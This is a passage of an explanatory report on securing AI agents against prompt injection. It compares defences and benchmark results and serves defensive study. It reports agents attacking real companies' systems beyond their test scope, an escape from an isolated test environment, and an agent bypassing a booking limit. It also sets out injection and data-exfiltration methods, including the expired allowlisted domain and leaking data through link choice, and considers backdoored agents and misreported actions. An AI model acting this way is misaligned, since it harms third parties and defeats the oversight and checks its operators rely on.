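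The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after it recognised that a target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it had already entered a system. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also says that the safeguards on its released models, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked this behaviour.

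Google confirmed a similar case in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test by Irregular in which it had unintended internet access. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google said that Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real, and that it did the companies no harm. Google told ETV Bharat, in effect, that its safety checks had worked as intended, but they took effect only after Gemini had entered the companies' systems.

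In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, argues that four controls were missing in the Gemini case: network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrow credentials and an independent check before each action. His team builds such guardrails, so he has an interest in recommending them, but the facts support him on network isolation, because every one of these intrusions needed an internet connection that nobody had meant to provide.

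A check on the type of action would have helped much less. The agents' task was to break into computers, so their commands were of the expected type and only the targets were wrong. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could search, and Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. A list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model, would not have depended on how Claude interpreted those instructions.

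Isolation can also fail when nobody has left a connection open. In an incident OpenAI disclosed on July 21, which Anthropic contrasts with its own, models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A misconfiguration is easier to find in advance than an unknown flaw. Anthropic says testing every path to the internet before the evaluations and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its Claude Code documentation recommends a similar small test of the sandbox, in which the user asks the agent to run commands that the sandbox should block. The agent has to run them because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

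## What harm can a manipulated agent do with permitted actions alone?

A check enforces a written policy, which only approximates the mandate. A working check lets through only actions that the policy allows, but some of those actions may fall outside the mandate. For example, an agent could pay a verified supplier for a bill the user never mentioned. The agent in Yu and colleagues' banking test similarly diverted injected payments to people in the account's history. Tighter rules block some of these actions, but they usually also block legitimate work.

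### A permitted destination in the wrong hands

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets them build agents that use those records. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found a way to make such an agent send customer data to a stranger. Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reproduces their report, which describes an attack in four steps:

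1. A stranger fills in a company's public enquiry form and puts instructions in the description field, which holds up to 42,000 characters. Salesforce stores the enquiry as a sales lead.
2. An employee later asks the agent to answer the lead's questions.
3. The agent follows the stranger's instructions as well as the employee's, and looks up the email addresses of other leads.
4. The agent's reply includes an image whose web address contains those email addresses. Loading the image sends them to whoever owns the domain.

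Salesforce had a guardrail against the last step, a list of domains from which its pages could load images. One domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for five dollars. The list then permitted requests to their server, because the check matched the domain's name without verifying who owned it.

Noma describes what an attacker could have done and does not report an actual theft. It reported the flaw on July 28 and published its account on September 25, after Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun to enforce a list of trusted addresses for everything its agents link to or call. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce called this list a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for cases where an injection has already succeeded. The company told Infosecurity Magazine (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*) that its patches prevent agents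 from sending output to untrusted addresses.

Salesforce therefore repaired one allowlist partly by enforcing another, which also needs maintenance. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators approve the addresses and may use wildcards that cover many of them, and the whole organisation shares one list. The agent may thus gain access to a domain that a colleague added for another purpose. The security firm PromptArmor advises against wildcards that cover sites where outsiders can post content, and recommends blocking images from domains that don't need to supply any.

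In August 2025, Salesforce also announced in its *Security Advisories* that a person would have to confirm more of the agents' actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. The actions it lists there all change something, whereas Noma's attack needed only a lookup and a reply.

An attacker can use a permitted destination without owning it. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* collects several cases. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, and PromptArmor showed that a prompt injection could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that lets anyone collect incoming requests.

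An agent can reveal information through its choice of which permitted address to open. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses that the user had entered or that appeared in search results or on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out facts about its user by following the links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer without Claude breaking the rule. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

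A manipulated agent can convey up to log₂ *k* bits by choosing which of *k* permitted addresses to visit, so *n* choices can convey up to *n* log₂ *k* bits. With 26 links per page, ten choices can convey up to about 47 bits, enough to spell any ten-letter name.

The best defense in all these cases is to permit less. A rule can allow only the user's account on a service instead of the whole service, and exact addresses instead of a wildcard. Each allowlist entry should also expire unless someone confirms that the account or address still has the same owner. Tasks that require open-ended browsing can't use such a short list, so users have to limit what information the agent can access while it browses.

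### Harmless permissions that combine into a leak

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Each is ordinary, and many useful agents have all three. GitHub's official MCP server provided all of them. It could read private code, read public issues that anyone can file, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private code.

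Vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by closing the outgoing route. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and a supplier can't fix a combination a user has assembled. Willison advises those users to avoid combining all three properties.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar advice into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

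- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three at once should not run unattended. It requires a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's main example is an agent that manages an inbox, where an email containing injected instructions could cause it to forward private messages. Each way of applying the rule has a different drawback for the user.

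| Property restricted | What the email agent may do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Process mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | Work in a test environment without sensitive data | Help with the real inbox |
| C | Send to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to strangers |

To enforce the rule, a check on single calls needs a record of which properties the agent has already used in the session, so that it can refuse the call that would add the third. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change blocks the attacker's route. For example, an agent can research a topic on the open web and then move to internal systems if it loses the ability to communicate. That ability has to stay off because any injected text is still in the agent's context.

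The rule excludes a lot of work that people want agents to do. Answering a customer's enquiry from the company's records involves all three properties, as in the Salesforce case. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't suit some uses that people want, such as background processes in which asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that companies are already deploying agents that often have all three properties.

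Paying a bill from a file also involves all three, because the file may contain a stranger's text, the agent has access to a bank account, and the payment moves money. Someone who wants the agent to do this unattended has to rely on Meta's exception for reliable validation. Checking the payee's account against the biller's verified account would meet it. The other exception, human approval, is weaker than it seems. Meta mentions users who confirm a warning without thinking, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

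Willison initially welcomed the rule. He pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that his trifecta covers only data theft, whereas Meta's third property also includes changes of state. He then objected, both there and in an online discussion (simonw, 2025), that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent without private data can still do harm. For instance, an agent that reads visitors' comments and edits a public website could deface the site on a commenter's instructions. Willison thinks an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

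### Steering a choice among permitted options

If a user asks an agent to buy good running shoes for under 100 dollars, hundreds of products satisfy the request. A check can verify the shop and the price, but the model decides which shoes are good. An attacker who influences that decision doesn't need the agent to make a forbidden call. The two hotel attacks that Shi and colleagues left out of Progent's tests worked this way.

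*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) investigates how a seller might exploit a buying agent. The study put eight products in a mock shop and recorded what an agent bought in 200 trials per product category, shuffling the products' positions each time. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their choices followed systematic patterns that the paper calls exploitable. In the next stage, a second model received the sales shares and rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent. Its instructions prohibited invented features and irrelevant keywords, so a filter for injections or false claims would have found nothing.

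Sellers can also manipulate pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered an image of a candy watch so that a model would process it much like a picture of an Apple Watch. OpenAI's browser agent ChatGPT Atlas recommended the candy watch, calling it "more premium" than its competitors. In a similar test, xAI's Grok recommended worn-out shoes over new ones. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the method works.

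Steering also affects people who make the final choice themselves. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two preregistered experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose e-books, some of them randomly sponsored. Active persuasion in conversation led people to pick sponsored books substantially more often than traditional search placement did. It is less clear that this harmed them, since people who had been through the conversation were not significantly less likely to keep their book when offered one dollar instead.

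*CAVEAT* (2026) makes the harm easier to measure by constructing tasks in which one product is known to be best for the user. Its simulated shop gives only true information but uses ranking, presentation and timing to promote a random set of other products. The catalogue and prices are the same with and without steering, so steering causes any worsening in the agent's choices. The benchmark probably understates the pressure on agents because it leaves out deceptive practices that some real platforms use. On the other hand, its shop always promotes the wrong products, while a real shop may sometimes promote the right one.

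An agent's provider may also have its own preferences. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines a provider that secretly steers an agent's recommendations. The agent keeps attention on the provider's product, relates that product to what it knows about the user, and offers help that supports the purchase. It doesn't change any facts or remove any alternatives, so a user who checked every statement might find no error.

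Crude attempts to manipulate an agent can backfire. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), researchers asked models to recommend wireless earbuds from 40 documents, one of which contained an explicit order to recommend a certain brand. Safety-trained models suppressed that brand instead. This protects users from clumsy promotion, but a seller could perhaps get a rival's brand suppressed by planting an obvious injection that promotes it.

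The range of permitted options limits the damage from steering. If *u*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the user, the loss is at most

max *u*(*a*) − min *u*(*a*), for *a* in *A*

A sponsor can reduce this harm by removing bad options from *A*, the set of allowed actions. Ordinary code can compare price, delivery date and return policy, and the user can pick from a short list. This works for buying a printer cartridge, but less well for choosing a restaurant with a nice atmosphere, because only the model or the user can judge atmosphere. A price ceiling limits the money spent, but it offers little protection against buying an unsafe car seat for a child.

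### False reports to the user

An agent can also do harm without a tool call, by misinforming its user. Suppose the message in the bill file leads the agent to tell the user that the biller has changed banks and that they should update the list of verified payees. A check would block the agent's payment to the new account. But the user is authorized to add the account to the list, and once they do, the check will allow the payment.

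Meta counts misinformation in an agent's reply among the less serious results of prompt injection, which its Rule of Two doesn't address. That seems to understate the harm when the user acts on the reply. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests to prevent data theft, doesn't prevent such misinformation either. OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison, acknowledges that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still affect an answer's accuracy.

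The program can show the user some facts directly, without passing them through the model. After a payment, for example, it can display the bank's own confirmation, with the recipient and amount, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. If the agent reports a change of bank details, the program should tell the user to confirm it by calling a phone number they already have. Summaries and advice are harder to protect because there is no authoritative record of the right answer. Showing the original passages next to a summary helps only users who read them, and many people ask for a summary to avoid reading the original.

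### Corrupted rules, tool descriptions and memory

The checks described so far also depend on rules and records that an attacker may be able to corrupt.

| What the attacker corrupts | Example | Best available reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A stranger's account gets onto the list of verified payees | Let only the operator change the list, through a route the agent can't use |
| Tool descriptions | A supplier's description tells the agent to send a copy of every file elsewhere | Review each description and refuse later changes until someone has reviewed them |
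| Stored memory | The agent saves a false account number and uses it weeks later | Store each note's source and keep treating it as untrusted |
| Trusted sources | An attacker forges a bill or takes over a supplier's mailbox | Compare the value with an independent record |

Mellafe Zuvic's strict standard allows no model output in the rules, even when the developer writes them offline, and no changes to the rules during a conversation. It would exclude every system in which a model drafts the task's rules, including Progent and ClawGuard. The standard suits a payment agent with a stable list of payees. A general assistant could hardly meet it, so its sponsor has to accept some risk that a model will write a bad rule.

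Memory is difficult to guard because it separates an injection from its effect. An agent may save an account number from a hostile email in March, then pay that account in May, when the saved note is the only hostile text in its context. A check that trusts everything in memory would accept the account number. If the email was labeled untrusted, copying that label to the note closes this gap, but only if the memory system supports labels. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, lists memory management among the design choices that matter for agent security, along with tool authorization and delegation.

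Third-party tools are already a practical concern. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, researchers have found hundreds of malicious agent extensions that steal data or inject instructions. Some attacks that used poisoned tool descriptions also succeeded against Li and colleagues' ToolFence.

Software packages raise a similar problem for coding agents. Willison imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, and give it a malicious command for doing so. Fetching files is a normal part of such work, and he isn't sure how any version of Claude Code's auto mode could protect against this.

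### When the agent itself is compromised

A check that compares a payment's recipient with a verified list refuses the same calls whether the agent is manipulated or compromised, as long as the check and the payment tool are intact. Other defences depend on the agent being unaltered. FIDES, for instance, treats a call as trusted if it derives only from trusted data, so a model with a backdoor could read only trusted data and still propose a harmful call that is labelled trusted. Screening incoming text doesn't help either if the agent can cause harm without reading hostile text. ToolFence's requirement that an account number appear in a particular source still applies, because ordinary code checks the number itself.

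A compromised agent may also be more persistent. Hostile text affects an ordinary agent only while it is in the context or memory, but an altered model could look for gaps in every session, or misbehave only when nobody is watching. It could also learn from refusals, since explaining a refusal helps an honest agent correct its call but reveals something about the rules to a hostile one. In Mellafe Zuvic's adaptive test, the attacking model received ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal and still got no unauthorized call through, but the policy was narrow and the test was short.

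Even unaltered models find ways around restrictions. In the Antigravity case, the file-reading tools blocked access to a file of login keys, and Gemini, following an injected instruction, tried a shell command instead. The Hacker News reported in August 2026 that, in tests by Aikido Security, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 got past a gym's booking limit and cancelled other people's reservations. A sponsor should therefore assume that a compromised agent will eventually take any harmful action the policy permits. A second model that reviews the agent's calls is a better safeguard if it comes from a different source, since two copies of one model may have the same backdoor.

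### Limiting the damage

A sponsor who can't rule out harmful permitted actions can still limit how much they cost. The O'Reilly article gives an example policy for a purchasing agent. The agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, but needs a person's approval above $10,000. The policy stops a fraudulent invoice for $1.2 million. But it doesn't limit the total, so the agent could still approve $1.2 million by itself, as 120 invoices of $10,000 each. The article also recommends rate limits, which a purchasing agent clearly needs.

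With a daily spending cap *D*, the loss is at most about

*D* × *T*

where *T* is the number of days until someone notices the problem and withdraws the agent's access. At 500 dollars a day, a user who checks the account once a month could lose 15,000 dollars, whereas one who gets an alert and reacts within a day would lose about 500. Fast detection can therefore matter as much as a low cap.

Call budgets restrict repeated actions that are harmless individually, such as sending emails or deleting files. They only weakly limit how much data an agent can leak through its choice of permitted actions. A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits, so an agent choosing among 26 links could reveal it in five calls. Few useful agents could work with a budget of fewer than five calls.

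Making actions reversible gives the sponsor time to respond. A bank can hold the first payment to a new account for a day, and an office system can keep deleted files for a month. An O'Reilly article suggests ranking an agent's actions by the worst harm each could do if run at the wrong time, and requiring a person's approval for those above a set threshold. It also warns that a long period without incidents can make people careless about connecting agents to more systems.

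Logs speed up detection if a person or program reads them. The enforcement point should write them, because a manipulated agent might give a false account of its actions. Refusals should trigger an alert, but the attacks described here may not cause any, so a monitor also has to look for unusual permitted actions, such as a sudden series of payments just below the approval threshold.

Each agent needs its own credentials so that the sponsor can revoke them after an alert without locking out the user or other agents. Credentials that expire within minutes reduce the damage if nobody responds to the alert. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can read belong to accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits.

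None of this recovers stolen data. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but in a case like Salesforce's, it couldn't take back its customers' email addresses from whoever received them.

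## How far do the test results carry?

A sponsor choosing between these checks can start from published benchmark scores. But a low attack success rate may be due to the model, the attacks, the tasks or the person who wrote the policy, as well as the check itself.

### AgentCap and Progent on the same attacks

AgentCap refuses a call if a sensitive argument came only from untrusted content. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested it on all 949 attack pairs in AgentDojo and on 1,054 attacks from an older benchmark, InjecAgent. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), InjecAgent scores an agent on prepared inputs rather than having it work through a whole task.

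| Benchmark and model | Attack success rate, no defence | With AgentCap | Utility under attack, no defence | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent, which has a model write each task's policy, on the same AgentDojo attacks. AgentCap had the lower attack success rate with both models. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agent completed 76 of 97 tasks (78.35%) under AgentCap and 66 (68.04%) under Progent. Under attack, Progent's utility was 59.64%. They attribute the gap to Progent's policies, which often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted from the request.

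GPT-4o wrote Progent's policies while the agent worked, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's themselves, one for each environment, using the tool specifications and the benchmark's descriptions of the user tasks. They froze these policies before the evaluation and included no rule against any particular injection. Still, someone who has read every task in advance knows which calls the agent will need. For InjecAgent, their policy also drew on the benchmark's list of the right tool for each task.

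The comparison also includes the two travel attacks that Progent's developers left out, which account for 40 of the 949 pairs. Each result comes from a single run, so the ten-task gap might differ in a second run.

With GPT-4o, about 48 attacks still succeeded on AgentDojo and 91 on InjecAgent. They fall into three groups:

- The attacker wanted the agent to write something in its answer, so there was no tool call to check.
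- The attacker changed an argument that the policy didn't list as sensitive.
- The policy did protect the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao classify the second and third groups as gaps in the policy, not failures of enforcement. That's a fair way to assess the software, but a sponsor who installs AgentCap also has to write a policy, and will probably leave similar gaps.

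Because of these gaps, AgentCap alone can't explain GPT-5.4's zero. AgentCap can't stop an attack on the text of an answer, and its policies had the same gaps for both models, so GPT-5.4 must have resisted some of the attacks itself or failed to carry them out.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

AgentCap did better than Progent when Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran both systems on the same attacks, even though Progent looks safer from the reported attack success rates. Shi and colleagues reported a rate of 1.0% for Progent with GPT-4o, against 5.09% for AgentCap with the same model.

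Progent's scores vary a great deal between studies. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) is an independent rerun that used a small open model and repeated the whole test three times. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo.

| Study | Agent's model | Environments | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
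| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | All four, without two travel attacks | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | Banking | 46.5% | 5.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Banking, Slack, travel | 58.6% | 8.2% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Eight user tasks each from banking, Slack and workspace | 25.8% | 4.2% |

Progent cut successful attacks 40-fold in its developers' test and six- to eightfold in the other three. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap.

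In some studies, the agent's model affects the result in two ways. Its resistance to injections affects how often attacks succeed, and in the tests by Yu and colleagues and by Narisetty and colleagues, it also generated Progent's policies. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate the policies and a weaker model to run the agent. Tests with a very resistant model can fail to show any difference between defences. With Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without any defence, so almost any defence would look nearly perfect.

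Scores also depend on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace environment because the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of the cases there. Narisetty and colleagues gave each environment equal weight in their average, whereas workspace gets more than half the weight in a score over all pairs of user and attacker tasks.

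Approval settings can change a result as well: with a careful human reviewer, Progent's 1.0% fell to zero.

A comparison within one paper avoids many of these problems, since both systems are tested with the same model and attacks. But the researchers running it have often built one of the systems and know how to configure it better than the other.

### What a zero means

In its test against an adaptive attacker, ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls. Suppose each call had the same independent probability *p* of getting through. The chance of seeing no success in *n* calls would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

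*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 29 calls, this is about 10%. For 949 attacks, it is about 0.3%.

At a rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

However, the 949 attacks on AgentDojo are not independent. The benchmark pairs 97 user tasks with only 35 attacker goals, so one weakness can decide the outcome of many pairs. If each goal counted as a single trial, the highest attack success rate compatible with the results would be about 8% instead of 0.3%. The right upper limit is between these two figures, assuming future attacks resemble those in the benchmark.

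Neither calculation suits a fixed rule. A model may follow an injection on one attempt and ignore it on the next, so it makes sense to speak of the injection's success rate. A fixed rule treats the same call the same way every time, so a call that gets through a gap once will always get through.

An early version of ScopeGate accepted any payment whose amount was "not a number". A single test with that value would have exposed the gap, which a thousand tests with ordinary amounts would have missed. For a fixed rule, the variety of test calls therefore matters more than their number, and reading the code may reveal more than testing.

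An attack succeeds only if the model proposes the harmful call and the rules allow it, and readers can't tell from a benchmark result of zero successful attacks which condition wasn't met. The statistics above do apply to the parts of a defence that use a model, such as Progent's policy writer or ToolFence's reviewer.

An attack success rate of zero is not evidence that a defence works if the attacks also fail without it. In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, no attack succeeded in the workspace environment with Progent, but none succeeded without it either. In the one run they examined, the injected text reached the agent, which ignored it and answered the user's question about the calendar.

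### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Fixed benchmarks usually contain attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can see what works and adjust. Ma and colleagues automated this process with a model that repeatedly rewrites an injection. The model receives only the success rate of each version, with no information about which defence it faces. The table shows seven of their results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

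| Defence | How it works | Utility without attacks | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A model removes injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | The agent follows a plan, and a model judges departures from it | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
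| Progent | Code checks calls against a model-written policy | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | Code refuses sensitive arguments from untrusted sources | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | The agent runs a program written from the request, and code checks where values came from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and CaMeL looked equally secure against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases and never against CaMeL. PIGuard flags text that reads like an instruction, so an attacker can get past it with text that reads like ordinary data. CaMeL checks where a value such as an account number came from, and that check doesn't depend on the wording around it.

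The adaptive figures are probably too low. Ma and colleagues allowed only six rounds of rewriting per attack and didn't let the attacker fall back on an existing attack that worked, which is why some adaptive rates are below the fixed ones. They also developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with one helper model and measured them with another. ROPE comes from some of the same researchers, so others need to confirm its good result.

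Narisetty and colleagues tried their own adaptive attack on the model that writes Progent's policies. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. They think their attack may have been weak, because the disguise meant to mislead the policy-writing model also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools on this kind of defence.

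The hardest test so far is an earlier study that both groups cite. They report that it gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and ample resources, and that the attackers beat most of the twelve published defences tested more than 90% of the time. All twelve relied on prompts, training or detectors, so the study can't show how a check on tool calls would do against equally strong attackers.

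Adaptive attacks also worked better when the user left more to outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave a detail to a document, like the bill payment. In the third group, the user asks the agent to do whatever a to-do list contains. Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases in the first group, 31.1% in the second and 54.2% in the third. (Only four tasks belong to the third group, so its figure is uncertain.)

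Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% in every group with the three main models. For Progent and DRIFT, this is partly because their rules for a vague request often allow only tools that read data. Those rules block the attacker's payment, but also any payment on the user's to-do list.

### Long tasks

AgentDojo's tasks are short, so an attacker has few chances to influence the agent. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 644 test cases in which the attack develops over many steps. For one type of attack, it compares a single injection with an attack spread over several pieces of content that the agent reads during its task.

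| Agent's model | Single injection succeeds | Attack over several steps succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.1 almost never failed against single injections, but the longer attack succeeded about ten times as often, so testing with single injections alone would make the model look safer than it is. The number of steps mattered more than how many times the attacker refined each message.

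Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences developed for single injections are hard to adapt to long attacks, but their results are mixed. Repeating the user's request at every step lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o only from 79.9% to 66.7%, while a detector lowered it to 12.7%. They don't report how much legitimate work the detector blocked.

They did not test any check at the tool boundary. ToolFence stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but with the same model it let 29.4% of attacks succeed on AgentLAB. Li and colleagues themselves warn that results on one benchmark don't establish robustness to other kinds of attack.

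### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, a defence can predict from the request that the agent will need to read the file and then send the money. *AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo while rarely facing a task where that plan is wrong.

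AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps. Each requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence can't ignore every outside instruction. The table shows results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
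| ProtectAI (a detector) | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL writes its program in advance, so it can't complete tasks that need steps the program doesn't contain. Its result of zero successful attacks is worthless to a user with such tasks, because an agent that completes nothing is easy to protect. Progent can change its policy during a task, but its model had trouble choosing permissions from a large set of tools, and the mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost everything useful.

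These results would be somewhat better with a user present. The agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so AgentDyn instructed them to finish without asking. In real use, a person could approve some of the missing steps. The model also matters, since Progent completed 25.0% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some checks on tool calls still work on open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues ran ROPE on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, and the agent completed 43.3% of its tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 2.9% of cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE reduced task completion more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. ROPE restricts where sensitive values may come from but leaves the order of steps open, which may explain why it suits these tasks better than a fixed plan does.

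AgentDyn is a better test of utility than of security. Its developers describe its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models, which have probably seen such attacks in training.

### Three costs

AgentCap's delays are too short for a user to notice, since the model takes seconds to write its next call. Over 10,000 repetitions, the median time was 0.067 milliseconds to issue a token and 0.080 milliseconds to verify one. Verifying a chain of three delegations took 0.151 milliseconds. These times don't include the hours somebody spends writing the policy.

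Rules and reviews generated by a model add much more overhead. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as an undefended agent. That figure can't be compared with the running times of ToolFence (1.63 times the original) and CaMeL (12.95 times), because calls and time are different measures. CaMeL's developers measured token use instead, and report an increase to only about 2.8 times the original.

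The third drawback is that the agent can't finish some legitimate work. Without attacks, AgentCap lowered utility on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the drops were 11.7 and 5.9 points, but that test had only 51 tasks without attacks, so they amount to six and three tasks.

Whether the added task failures are acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in 1,000 contained an attack, and AgentCap performed as it did on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Over 100,000 tasks, it would prevent about 41 successful attacks and cause about 3,100 legitimate tasks to fail, or roughly 76 failures for each attack prevented. That would be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account, but not for one that only sorts newsletters.

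A defence can also reduce utility more than it improves security. DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted more than 90% of the fixed attacks without an added defence. PIGuard stopped the rest but reduced utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

### Evidence from real use

All the studies compared in this section are benchmarks or controlled tests. None counted how many attacks a check stopped or missed in a working organisation.

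Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's auto mode are closer to everyday use, because they include ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. But a model reviews the calls in auto mode, and the model's rate of wrong blocks doesn't predict how often a fixed allowlist would refuse legitimate work.

A sponsor can measure refusals fairly easily by running a policy in log-only mode. Missed attacks are much harder to count. The log records an attack that stayed within the rules as an ordinary permitted call, and nobody may notice it until, for example, a supplier complains about an unpaid bill. A year without known incidents could mean that the check works, that nobody attacked, or that nobody looked for attacks that got through. To tell these apart, a sponsor can plant harmless test injections in the agent's real inbox and see which ones lead to a call that the check allows.
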